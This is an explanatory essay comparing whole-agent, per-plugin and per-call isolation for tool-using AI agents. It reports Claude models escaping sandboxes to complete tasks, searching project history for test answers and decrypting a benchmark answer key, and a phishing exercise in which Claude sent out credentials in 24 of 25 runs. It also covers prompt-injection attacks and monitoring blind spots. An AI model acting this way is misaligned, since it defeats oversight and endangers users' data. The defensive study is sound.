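# Choosing the granularity of containment for tool-using AI agents: whole-agent isolation, per-plugin isolation and per-call sandboxing

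## What can be isolated, and what the choice affects

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, reading web pages or posting messages. Containment (isolation and sandboxing mean much the same) puts some of that software behind a boundary, so that a fault or an attack on one side does limited damage on the other. Browsers, phones and cloud servers have worked this way for years. Agents add a design choice because an agent is several programs working together. A developer can draw one boundary around all of them, one around each plugin, or a new one around every action. The granularity of containment is the size of the piece that each boundary encloses.

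*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research and finds it moving away from instructing the model to behave and towards limits that the system's structure enforces whatever the prompt says. According to *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, most users of such agents still run them directly on their own machines.

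### The agent loop and its tools

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text, usually on its provider's servers, and a separate program called the agent loop turns that text into actions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The loop builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The loop carries out any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call, which can take hundreds of calls for a single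 request.

Some tools ship with the agent, and others come from plugins, which are separately written programs. Most plugins now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. Zhou, Chai and colleagues explain in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) that MCP gives agents a common way to discover tools, inspect the inputs they expect and call them, so developers don't have to write a new adapter for each service. Developers call a plugin that follows MCP an MCP server, even when it is a small program on the user's laptop.

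Everything that the tools return goes into one shared context, the running transcript that the model reads before each step. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text in this context. This affects every design below, because a boundary around a tool limits which files and networks the tool's program can touch but does not control the text that the tool sends back. That text can change what the model does next with all the other tools.

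Suppose a coding agent has four tools: a file editor, a shell for running commands, a web fetcher and an issue-tracker plugin. The plugin holds an access token, a secret string that lets anyone who has it read and change the project on the tracker's website. A stranger has reported a bug in a public issue, and a developer asks the agent to fix it. The agent makes 200 tool calls: 120 shell commands to search the code and run tests, 60 calls to read or edit files, 15 to fetch documentation, and 5 to the plugin to read the issue and post the fix.

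### Isolation technologies

Programs access files, networks and devices through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux has about 350 system calls, implemented in tens of millions of lines of code. A sandboxed program that can trigger a flaw in that code may gain control of the machine. Isolation technologies differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a sandboxed program can reach.

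The lightest is the process sandbox, a set of operating-system rules about which files, network addresses and system calls one process may use. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent: commands may read files, may write only inside the project folder, and by default have no network. Nearly everything else stays shared. The process runs on the host's kernel and works on the host's real files. The developers of gVisor, an isolation project that began at Google, point out the weakness here, which is that one kernel both enforces the rules and serves whatever calls the rules permit. (They are promoting an alternative, but the point is sound.)

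Linux containers give a group of processes its own process list, file tree and network interfaces, and cap its memory and processor time. The host's kernel still answers the processes' system calls. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) reported that the container software Docker blocked only 44 of these calls by default. Because containers share the kernel, a kernel bug that one can trigger affects them all, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on running agents in small virtual machines. Isolation also depends on the software that starts containers, so operators have to patch it along with the kernel. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026) describes flaws in the standard start-up program, in 2024 and again in 2025, that let containers reach protected files on the host.

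gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This one is an ordinary program, written in a memory-safe language, and it answers the system calls of whatever runs inside the sandbox. In the version that Anjali and colleagues studied, it supported 237 calls from the inside and could itself make only 53 to the host, or 68 if the operator let it use the host's networking. A separate helper process handles files. What the sandbox still shares with the host is the real kernel, behind that much narrower opening, and the processor. An attacker would normally need one flaw in gVisor and another in the host. The price is compatibility, since a program that depends on a kernel feature that gVisor lacks cannot use it. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes on claude.ai in gVisor containers.

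A microVM gives the workload its own full Linux kernel on a simulated computer. The hypervisor uses processor features to keep the guest's memory apart from the host's, and a small host program imitates a disk, a network card and little else. Amazon released the best-known microVM system, Firecracker, in 2018. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that Lambda, Amazon's cloud-function service, needed to scale faster than traditional virtual machines allowed. Firecracker uses only 36 host system calls. The guest still shares the hypervisor, the program that imitates its devices and the hardware with the host, plus any folder or channel that the operator opens for it.

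A full virtual machine imitates a more complete computer than a microVM does and boots an ordinary operating system. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, uses one. The guest has its own kernel, file system and process list, and the only host files it contains are those in a folder the user picked and a settings folder. A full VM shares the same kinds of things with the host as a microVM, but it usually has more device-imitating code, which takes more memory and gives an attacker more code to target.

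The order from weakest to strongest is only a rough guide, especially at the top. Anjali and colleagues note that Firecracker runs with fewer host calls and fewer privileges than QEMU, the usual software for full VMs. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware in itself makes a system safer, because much depends on what the host exposes to the guest. At the bottom of the order, a strict process sandbox around a program with narrow needs can expose less of the kernel than a default container does. gVisor and Firecracker both wrap their own host-side programs in strict process sandboxes.

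One measurement weakens the ranking. Anjali and colleagues ran four workloads on each platform and counted the distinct lines of host kernel code that executed. The count was 63,163 for plain Linux, 77,392 for Firecracker, 90,595 for containers and 91,161 for gVisor, so a narrower interface to the host kernel did not mean that less kernel code ran. This does not reverse the ranking, because the workloads were ordinary benchmarks on 2020 software and an attacker cannot necessarily control every line that executes.

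WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, does not fit on this scale. A WebAssembly module makes no system calls. It can only compute and call functions that the host program supplies, so it cannot read files unless the host supplies a function for reading them. *SideKernel* groups WebAssembly with the Java virtual machine, as isolation inside a language runtime. The module runs inside the runtime's process, so its isolation depends on the runtime having no flaws.

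WebAssembly is limited by which software will run on it. shayon.dev first described it as unworkable for arbitrary code, but a week later added a correction from Willison that Python and several scientific libraries have WebAssembly builds. In the bug-fixing example, the issue-tracker plugin could plausibly be a WebAssembly module, but the shell would be much harder to run this way because it has to start compilers and test suites.

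### Strength and extent

How strong a boundary is and how much it encloses are separate choices, though people often confuse them. Claude Code illustrates the difference. Its built-in command sandbox uses an open-source package, the sandbox runtime, to apply process-sandbox rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, this sandbox encloses only shell commands. The file tools and web fetcher run outside it under separate permission rules, and plugins on the user's machine run outside it with the user's full access. A user can widen the boundary without changing the mechanism by running all of Claude Code inside the same runtime. Anthropic's comparison of the options shows that this also encloses the file tools and plugins. To strengthen this wider boundary, the user can replace the runtime with a container or virtual machine.

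Saying that an agent "runs in a VM" indicates how strong the isolation is but not what is inside it, such as whether the access token is in the VM with the code. gVisor's developers acknowledge that an attacker who takes over a program inside the sandbox gets everything the sandbox may access, and they recommend separate sandboxes for separate customers. The same reasoning applies to separate tools.

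Agent builders can choose among four main units to isolate. The largest is the session, which puts the agent loop, its tools and its working files behind one boundary (whole-agent isolation). The first version of Claude Cowork worked this way. A session boundary usually lasts as long as the task. *TideSand* (2026), a paper on sharing machines among agent sandboxes, explains that later actions build on earlier ones, so the sandbox has to keep files, running processes and memory between calls.

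Code-execution isolation encloses only the code that the agent runs and leaves the agent loop outside. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, describes this pattern in the open-source agent OpenHands, where a controller on the host sends actions to a small server inside a container. Anthropic later moved Cowork to the same pattern and also moved local plugins out of the virtual machine. Jing and colleagues see a general trend toward this design, which they describe as separating the brain from the hands. The isolated part can be quite small. Bolin writes that in Codex the sandbox applies only to the shell tool, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

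Per-plugin isolation gives each plugin its own compartment and permissions. The research system IsolateGPT works this way and lets third-party components interact only through interfaces that require permission, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

The smallest unit is the single tool call. Some designs create a new sandbox for each call and discard it afterwards, while others keep one working environment and change the rules from call to call. *Sandlock* (2026) is a tool built for this scale, on the premise that containers and microVMs are too cumbersome for a Python run that lasts 50 milliseconds. Designers can also place one unit inside another, which is called nested isolation.

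The table applies the four units to the bug-fixing agent, assuming the token sits in a file on the same machine. Here, a tool can "reach" the token if the program behind the tool runs with enough access to read that file.

| Unit | What one boundary encloses | Tools that can reach the token |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Whole agent | The loop, all four tools, the token, the working files | All four |
| Executed code | The shell, the programs it starts, the working files | Editor, fetcher and plugin; also the shell, if its rules let it read that file |
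| Plugin | The issue-tracker plugin and its token | The plugin |
| Call | One command, edit, fetch or plugin request | The plugin, during its 5 calls |

Configuration can change any row of the table. Claude Code's command sandbox allows reading by default, so a shell command there could read the token unless the user blocks that file, though it would have trouble sending the token anywhere with the network off. The plugin row holds only if the other tools cannot access the plugin's compartment, and an unconfined shell on the host may well be able to. A broker can also keep the token out of the isolated environment entirely. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine contains only a placeholder, and a proxy on the host inserts the real credential when a request goes out to an approved address.

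None of the options in the table stops the agent from using the token. The model can always call the plugin to post, edit or delete something, and the plugin will do so with its own credential, without any other tool having to read it. The token's scope limits the damage this can cause.

In the last row, the token is available in 5 calls out of 200. This comes close to a principle from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), that a program should have the least privilege its job requires. Browsers later applied this principle on a large scale. Krzyzanowski's *Application Sandboxing* (2020) describes how browser makers had no good way to restrain the code in early plug-ins, and how Google tried to solve this with Native Client, which ran such code inside two nested sandboxes. Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, now keeps pages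 from different websites in separate processes, so an attacker who takes over one page does not automatically get data from another site's page. Krzyzanowski also cautions that Java's sandbox looked simple to build but kept producing bugs for over twenty years.

### Three sources of trouble and five tests

A plugin may be malicious from the start. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews agent "skills", which are add-on packages of instructions that sometimes include programs. It describes a campaign that got nearly 1,200 malicious skills into a major marketplace and stole API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials. The marketplace failed to keep these skills out, so an installed add-on should have its own limits instead of the user's full access. Such limits protect the rest of the machine, but they cannot protect the token in the example, since the plugin needs it to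 work.

A prompt injection can succeed even if none of the programs involved is malicious. A stranger's bug report can contain text that the model takes for instructions, which the agent then follows using its own tools and permissions. Auditing the plugin does not help because, as Anthropic observes, an audited connector can still deliver poisoned data. Training helps a good deal, but some attacks still succeed. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attackers succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. Anyone designing a containment boundary should therefore assume that the agent inside it will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions.

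Finally, the agent may itself try to get out. This does not require malice. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox in order to complete the task they had, and expects more capable models to make fewer plain errors while getting better at finding routes around restrictions. The defensive lesson it draws covers all three sources of trouble: a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it, whoever is to blame. (Anthropic also counts the careless or ill-meaning user as a risk.)

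Against these three, designs differ on five tests. One is attack surface, which is everything outside a boundary that something inside can send input to. This includes system calls, a broker's interface, an approved website and a shared folder that a host program later opens. Dividing an agent into compartments leaves less inside each one but adds interfaces between them, so the net effect has to be measured.

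Lateral movement is the spread of a compromise from one component to others that should have been separate, for example from a test script in the shell to the issue tracker's token. It can also happen through the shared context, without any software flaw. Blast radius is the most damage possible if everything inside a boundary is compromised.

Breakage is legitimate work that fails or stalls because of a boundary. Installing a library fails if the package server is not on the egress allowlist, the list of network destinations that a sandbox permits. A test server that the agent starts in call 40 is gone by call 41 if each call gets a new sandbox. Overhead is the added time, memory and administration. Some of it occurs once per session, and some occurs up to 200 times with per-call sandboxing.

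Resistance to active escape is how well a boundary holds when the agent inside is trying to get out. It overlaps with attack surface, but a count of exposed interfaces describes only the sandbox's design. An agent that can make 200 calls can probe the sandbox as deployed, including flaws such as a folder shared by mistake or a missing patch.

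## The case for isolating the whole agent

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* opens with the danger that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. The agent in the bug-fixing example can therefore open any file that the developer can. Any list the developer wrote of things the agent must not do would have gaps. With whole-agent isolation, the developer instead decides what goes inside the boundary and what may cross it. Those limits apply to every action the agent takes, including actions nobody thought of.

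Anthropic set out the reasoning in its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude. Better training and safeguards keep making agents less likely to do harm, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents get more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. To cap the damage, a company can supervise what an agent does or restrict what it can do. Supervision always misses something. In Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, a second model decides which actions can go ahead without asking the user, and it still lets through about 17% of overeager actions.

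Better models do not remove the problem. Anthropic has seen Claude search a project's history for the answers to a coding test and, on another occasion, work out which benchmark it was taking and decrypt the answer key. Hardly anyone would have written a rule against either in advance. A boundary might not have stopped them either, because it limits what an agent can access but not how the agent uses that access, and the project history was presumably among the files Claude was allowed to read.

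Isolating the whole agent also requires less custom code than separating every tool, because each separated tool needs its own interface, which somebody has to write. Anthropic advises being wary of custom components. It reports that hypervisors, system-call filters and container software, which attackers have spent years trying to break, held in all its products, while the pieces it had built around them failed, including a proxy that let data out through an approved domain.

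AWS, Amazon's cloud division, makes a similar case for AgentCore Runtime, a service that runs each user session in its own microVM and destroys the microVM afterwards. AWS promises "deterministic security even when working with non-deterministic AI processes". The limits are deterministic in the sense that the hypervisor applies them the same way whatever the model does, but hypervisors have bugs, so AWS can't guarantee that the limits will always hold.

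### A test of the model's judgment

The best evidence for limits of this kind comes from a controlled exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a phishing email that looked like a colleague asking for help and included a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt read like ordinary task instructions but also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic reports that Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt.

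That number is startling next to the prompt-injection benchmark described earlier, where single attempts almost never succeeded. The two tests differ in where the instructions came from. Here the user supplied them, and Anthropic's model-level safeguards look for actions that depart from what the user wants, so a classifier had no departure to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, with egress controls to block the transfer and file-system limits to keep the credentials out of reach.

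After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal chat to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

All 25 runs used one prompt, so the result indicates how reliably a well-made phish works once a user has fallen for it, not how often phishing succeeds in general. The result doesn't favor one granularity over another, because a process sandbox around shell commands would also have protected the credentials if it had blocked both the credentials folder and the network, and if no tool outside the sandbox could have read and sent them. The test does show that neither the model nor a trusting user can be relied on as the last line of defense. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*, a trade-press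 summary, likewise concludes that the controls have to block credential theft even when the request looks authorized.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of containment in each of its three main agent products. The choice depends partly on where the agent runs and partly on how well the typical user can judge what it is about to do.

On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, and each session has its own temporary file system. The container mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps customers safe from one another. Because gVisor had already faced years of attack, Anthropic focused its review before launch on the newer parts around it. The drawback is that Claude can do less, because it has no lasting workspace and can't access the user's own files.

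Claude Code has to work on the developer's machine, with its files, shell and network. At launch it could read files freely but asked permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this was reasonable because most users were developers who could judge a shell command. Within weeks many were approving requests without much attention, so the company added the process sandbox described earlier. Most commands inside it run without a prompt.

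That sandbox cannot protect anything until it is running. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in how Claude Code started up, which allowed code from an untrusted project to run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic now ignores a project's settings until the user has agreed, and it advises other developers to treat local project files with as much suspicion as a request from the internet.

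Anthropic built Claude Cowork for office workers and did not expect them to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that was always on and did not depend on the user's expertise. The first version ran in a full VM on the hypervisors that come with macOS and Windows. The user's credentials stayed in the host's password store, and the VM received only a session token, which Anthropic could revoke without affecting the user's own login. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operated outside the VM's kernel, so they would hold even if Claude gained full administrator rights inside the VM. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four simple.

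In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside this VM, as an ordinary user of the guest system. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can cause that process to run a command without protection. The first version of Cowork had no process outside the VM that could grant such an exception.

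Exceptions weaken a sandbox even without an attack. Anthropic lists several in its documentation for Claude for Government, a version for US agencies. In its coding sessions, users can exempt particular commands from the process sandbox and let sandboxed commands read or change more files. On Linux, commands can run without the sandbox if a required package is missing, and on Windows these sessions have no process sandbox. Each exception has a sensible reason, but a company that relies on the sandbox would have to check every machine to know whether it is on.

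### Why the loop and the plugins moved out

At first, Cowork ran entirely inside the VM. If the VM did not start, Cowork was unusable, and the user had no working agent to ask for help. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution in the VM, so that Claude could still answer and help find the fault when the VM failed.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM, where they were harder to audit and tended to break when a VM update changed software they depended on. Some could not work there at all because they had to connect to another program on the user's computer, such as a database. On the host, Anthropic treats them like any other software a user might install, and lets a company's administrators decide which to allow.

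Anthropic describes the loss of security from moving the agent loop out of the VM as minimal, arguing that the VM still controls which files and networks the agent's code can reach, but it doesn't support this with a test. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, file reads and writes in the user's chosen folders, web fetches and local plugins now run directly on the device, outside the VM, and the application's own permission system controls them. Anthropic's own advice implies that this permission system is a concern, because the company wrote it and few attackers have tested it. Anthropic also warns other developers about a mistake in checking file paths that would let an agent reach files outside an authorized folder.

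The claim holds up fairly well for the code that Claude writes. The loop is again outside the boundary, but it has narrower powers than the process in Claude Code. Anthropic says that in the government version, Cowork always runs shell commands in the VM and has no mode that bypasses permissions. It also says that if the VM fails, commands stop with an error message while the file and web tools keep working. A VM failure therefore disrupts some of the user's work without removing the protection.

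Plugins lost more containment when they moved to the host. A malicious plugin inside the original VM could damage only the mounted folders and whatever else was in the guest. On the host, it runs under the user's account and can reach whatever the user can. The administrator's decision to allow the plugin has replaced the VM boundary, which is workable for a company that vets its software but weak protection for a person who installs plugins from the internet.

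Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* presents a similar move as a gain in security. The hosted service it describes began with the agent loop, the session's records and Claude's working environment in one container. The code that Claude wrote ran next to the service's credentials, so a prompt injection could reach them just by getting Claude to look around its own environment. An attacker with those credentials could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrowing the credentials' permissions, but that would have meant guessing what Claude could not do with a limited token, and the guess might be wrong for the next model.

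Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the container and put the credentials where the code could not reach them. For code repositories, the service uses the access token while setting up the sandbox, and later uploads and downloads work without Claude handling the token. For plugins, a broker looks up the right credential in a separate store and makes the call. Even the agent loop never receives the credentials, according to Anthropic. The change also improved reliability, because a container failure no longer ended the whole session.

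The difference between the two cases comes from where the credentials were kept. The hosted service had kept them inside the shared container, which made it dangerous. Cowork had kept them out of its VM from the start, so moving the agent loop could not bring the same benefit. A developer can therefore run the loop inside the boundary, as long as the valuable credentials stay outside.

Cowork then changed again. Legouge (2026) reported in *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC* that since October 6, 2026, new tasks on the Pro and Max subscriptions have run in Anthropic's cloud, and users can no longer choose to work only on their own computer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent loop and the code once more share one sandbox, which Anthropic creates for each session and destroys when the session ends. A proxy outside the sandbox controls all egress,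 and the tokens for connected services never enter the sandbox. When the agent needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app checks the request and supplies the file, but only from folders that the user has connected.

| Version of Cowork | Agent loop | Code that Claude runs | Local plugins |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| First version | In the VM | In the VM | In the VM |
| Revised local version | On the user's computer | In the VM | On the user's computer |
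| Cloud version | In a sandbox on Anthropic's servers | In the same sandbox | Outside the sandbox |

User complaints, rather than security, were the main reason for this change. Willison (2026), in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, quotes an Anthropic employee who said users disliked the local VM's use of disk space and battery, its effect on performance, and having work stop when they closed the laptop. The change reduces privacy because any local file the agent opens now goes to Anthropic's servers. Existing local tasks can continue on the device, and the government version still uses a local VM.

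This history weakens the strict form of the whole-agent position and supports a looser one. Anthropic has kept a hard boundary around executed code in every version. It moved the loop outside that boundary for reliability and put it back when the sandbox moved to servers, and it reports no case in which either arrangement let an attacker through. It also moved local plugins outside and has kept them there. In practice, isolating the whole agent has come to mean isolating the loop and the code it runs, while keeping credentials and some tools outside the boundary. Outsiders have to rely mostly on Anthropic's own account. Willison praised that account for its detail, and said he often cannot tell how far to trust sandboxing products because their makers document them so poorly.

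### One microVM per session

In April 2026, the container company Docker launched a product that puts each agent session, including the agent itself, in its own microVM. Docker explains the choice in *Why MicroVMs* (2026), which is also marketing for the product: "An LLM deciding its own security boundaries is not a security model." Instead, a user or administrator sets the file access, network rules and credentials before the agent starts, and infrastructure outside the agent enforces them.

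Docker's argument against using its own containers is specific to coding agents, which often have to build and run containers themselves. To do that from inside a container, an agent usually needs elevated privileges, which undo much of the isolation. Each of Docker's microVMs therefore has a private copy of the Docker software with no connection to the copy on the host. Docker rejects ordinary VMs as too slow and heavy for short sessions, and WebAssembly as too limited for a coding agent.

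Inside the microVM, the agent has administrator rights and can install any software. This is consistent with Docker's *Isolation layers*, which states that the hypervisor provides the isolation, not separate privileges inside the VM. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a post by a member of the company's Captains program, says the design leaves the agent free to act but limits where its actions can have effects. Finer restrictions would keep getting in the way of an agent that has to install packages and build software.

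One part of Docker's design conflicts with the advice to use well-tested components. Firecracker did not run on macOS or Windows, so Docker wrote its own program to create and manage the microVMs. The program relies on each operating system's hypervisor interfaces, which have a longer record, but the program itself is new. Docker's reason is that developers skip a sandbox if it is slow or awkward on their machine. The tradeoff is defensible because even a well-tested boundary gives no protection if nobody turns it on, but it gives up some of the assurance that standard components would provide.

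Docker also claims that the agent has "no path back to the host", but its security documentation lists connections that do cross the boundary, including the project folder, network traffic to approved destinations, and a gateway to plugins. As in *Tracekit Box*, a proxy on the host adds login details to outgoing requests. Local MCP servers run on the host with the host's permissions, and Docker tells users to treat them as trusted software. Anthropic made the same exception, and Docker arrived at it separately. In the bug-fixing example, the issue-tracker plugin and its token would both be outside the microVM if the developer ran the plugin locally.

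Others have adopted the session as the unit of containment. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS had launched Lambda MicroVMs, which give each user session or agent its own Firecracker VM and preserve its state for up to eight hours. The University of Cambridge has published guidance for its developers on Docker's version. Adoption shows that people can work this way, but it is not evidence that the boundary contains the agent.

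### Harm inside the boundary

A single boundary does not separate the things inside it from one another. Pluto Security, which examined Cowork's VM, thought the design kept code away from the host well but described its interior as permissive. If the bug-fixing agent runs a malicious test script, the script can interfere with any other tool in the same VM and alter the project files. Some of those files are the developer's real work, because a sandbox without access to the project would be little use.

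Anthropic concedes that a compromised Claude could damage the folder the user has shared. It argues that the damage should stop there, at least until the user connects other services, and that the user chooses what to share. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option guards against the loss of whole files, but the agent can still ruin their contents.

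Docker goes further with what it calls clone mode, in which the agent can read the developer's repository but works on a private copy inside the microVM. Its edits reach the host only when the developer fetches them. Docker acknowledges that the agent can still read everything in the repository folder, including files containing passwords that the developer never meant to share. For more separation, the user can start a sandbox with no project folder.

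An ordinary shared folder puts no boundary between the agent's edits and the host's files. This matters because some project files run automatically during normal development work, and on the host they run with the developer's permissions. Docker advises developers to review everything the agent has changed before using it, as they would a contribution from a stranger.

That advice is sound, but it depends on human attention, which isolating the whole agent was supposed to make less important. The developer who wrote Docker's post on untrusted workloads admits that after using Claude Code to rebuild a blog with 146 posts and more than 6,000 images, he checked that the site looked right and loaded quickly but did not check each changed file. He argues that more isolation would not help here, since the agent has to write files and the developer has to use them. Clone mode partly addresses the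 problem by setting a definite point for review, before the changes reach the host.

Sharing can also weaken the separation between sessions. Docker lets several sandboxes use one store of skills (add-on instructions and scripts), though users can opt out. Docker warns that a sandbox with write access to the store can change the skills an agent in another sandbox later follows, which puts all the sandboxes that share the store in the same trust boundary.

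These approaches protect the host and its credentials better than they protect one tool from another. Docker chose not to aim for separation inside the VM, so keeping the test script away from another tool in the same session requires a further boundary.

### What security software cannot see

Companies often install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch running programs and files for signs of an attack. A VM that contains an agent also prevents this software from monitoring what the agent does. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why they could not see inside the VM, and Anthropic acknowledged that the whole VM appears to EDR as a single opaque process. It offered event logs that administrators could export afterwards, but conceded that this was not the same as live monitoring.

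Critics thought this inadequate. In July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance objected that Cowork's activity was missing from Anthropic's audit logs, its data exports and its Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. The log export was the only built-in alternative, and by default it left out prompts and tool names. The alliance reported a consensus against using Cowork for regulated work, such as health care, without extra monitoring tools.

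Anthropic closed part of the gap in August. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta feature that let enterprise customers retrieve the user's identity and a transcript of each session, including prompts, responses and tool activity. The feature does not help agencies on the government version, where, according to Anthropic, the server never records tool calls or conversations. These agencies have a log on the user's disk and can export records of tool calls to their own systems for later review.

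A transcript records what the agent asked for and what came back. This is useful to an auditor, but it may not show everything that ran. If Claude installs a package and the installer starts another program without reporting it, the transcript may contain only the command and its output, while endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on an ordinary computer could detect the second program as it started. Anthropic tells companies that EDR cannot inspect the local VM, and that cloud sessions run entirely outside the computers EDR monitors.

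The blind spot comes from using a VM, so isolating only code execution in a VM creates it too. Moving local plugins to the host makes them easier to monitor but also gives them access to the rest of the user's computer.

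## The case for isolating each plugin or each tool call

A microVM around the bug-fixing agent keeps a malicious test script away from the rest of the developer's laptop, but not from the issue tracker's token if the token is in the same VM. People who favor smaller boundaries start their argument with this gap.

decodebytes, in *Why your microVM sandbox solves a particular problem very well*, separates two questions. One is whether code in a sandbox can break out and affect the host. The other is how much harm a program can do with the files and keys it already has. decodebytes, who admires microVMs, considers them a strong answer to the first question and no answer to the second. An agent that sends cloud credentials to a stranger because of a prompt injection has not escaped from anything. Neither has an agent that misreads its task and deletes a production database, which decodebytes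 thinks is the far more common kind of accident.

According to the same post, a VM works at the wrong scale because a hypervisor manages whole disks and network cards and cannot express a rule such as "read `src/` but not `secrets/`". This is true of the hypervisor itself, but products built on one can add finer controls. Claude Cowork mounts only the folders that the user picks, and Docker's proxy limits where its microVMs can connect. However, a single boundary cannot apply different rules to the different tools inside it.

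The four tools in the bug-fixing example need different access. The shell needs the project files and a package server. The fetcher needs the web but no files, and the plugin needs its token and the tracker's website. A boundary around all four has to permit everything any of them needs, so the test script ends up with the token and a network connection to send it over. *Sandlock* uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous version of this mixture, which combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

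Many of the people making this argument offer their own tools, as Docker did when it argued for microVMs. decodebytes is promoting nono, a sandbox with rules for individual files and hosts. *Sandlock* presents the approach of Multikernel Technologies, where its lead author works. University researchers produced the two most detailed evaluations, of IsolateGPT and AgentBound, but they were also testing systems they had built.

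### IsolateGPT: a separate model for each app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) tackled the problem when ChatGPT and similar products had just begun to support third-party apps. An app was usually a description written for the model plus the addresses of some web services. The chat system loaded every app's description into one context, alongside the user's conversation. One app could therefore obtain what the user had told another, and its description could change how the model used other apps.

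IsolateGPT, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, gives each app a compartment called a spoke. A spoke is a separate process with its own instance of a language model and its own memory. A trusted program called the hub connects the spokes to the user and to one another. If the user asks the system to email a report that is stored on a cloud drive, the request goes through these steps:

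1. The hub's planner, which is also a language model, decides that the email app should handle the request and that the drive app may have to help.
2. The hub starts the email spoke. With the user's consent, it passes on the request and any stored personal data that the app needs.
3. The email spoke's model makes its own plan and finds that it needs a file. It has a list of functions that apps can offer, but it can't tell which apps the user has installed.
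4. The spoke requests the file-retrieval function from the hub, which returns a fixed format for the request and another for the reply.
5. The hub compares the request with its original plan and shows the user a permission dialog. If the plan did not include this exchange, the dialog carries a warning.
6. If the user agrees, the hub forwards the message to the drive spoke. The reply comes back the same way, again with the user's permission.

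The components that pass these messages are ordinary code with no language model in them, so prompt injection does not work on them. They drop any message in the wrong format. Software can check a date or a number, but free text could contain instructions, and Wu and colleagues found no reliable way to screen it, so they involve the user. Users can grant lasting permission for two apps to work together, but they must still approve any irreversible action, such as sending an email.

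To test the design, Wu and colleagues built a second system with the same features but no isolation, and ran both on GPT-4. They used 1,598 attacks, most from an existing benchmark. On average, 20.2% succeeded against the system without isolation. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, which always carried a warning, and the rest failed before that point.

Whether the 7.6% would have succeeded depends on what the user clicks. Wu and colleagues left the design of a full permission system to later work, so their results don't settle this. Claude Code users were approving requests without much attention within weeks, which is a reason to expect that some people would click through the warnings. It should help that the warnings appear only when a request departs from the plan.

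The case studies are in some ways more persuasive, because they show harm that a conventional sandbox would miss. In one, a malicious ride-hailing app got the shared model to add $10 to a competitor's fare whenever the user compared prices. Under IsolateGPT, the app's instructions reached only its own model, and the competitor's fare stayed correct. Two other cases involved no attacker. A travel app asked for "personal information" in its description, and the system without isolation gave it the user's history of heart surgery, which the user had shared to book a doctor's appointment. When a user with a fiction-writing app and a symptom checker asked about fatigue and pain, the shared model drew on both apps and gave a diagnosis mixed with a story.

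Isolation did not make the system less capable on the benchmark tasks. With or without it, the system got every task right when the task called for one app or for several that worked separately, and 95% right when apps had to collaborate. For queries that needed no app, the benchmark measured how closely each answer matched a reference text, and the two versions scored almost the same. Isolation did make the system slower. The headline figure is an added time of under 30% for 75.73% of queries, but this depends heavily on the mix of queries, and 42 of the 103 tested used no app.

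| Type of query | Number | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
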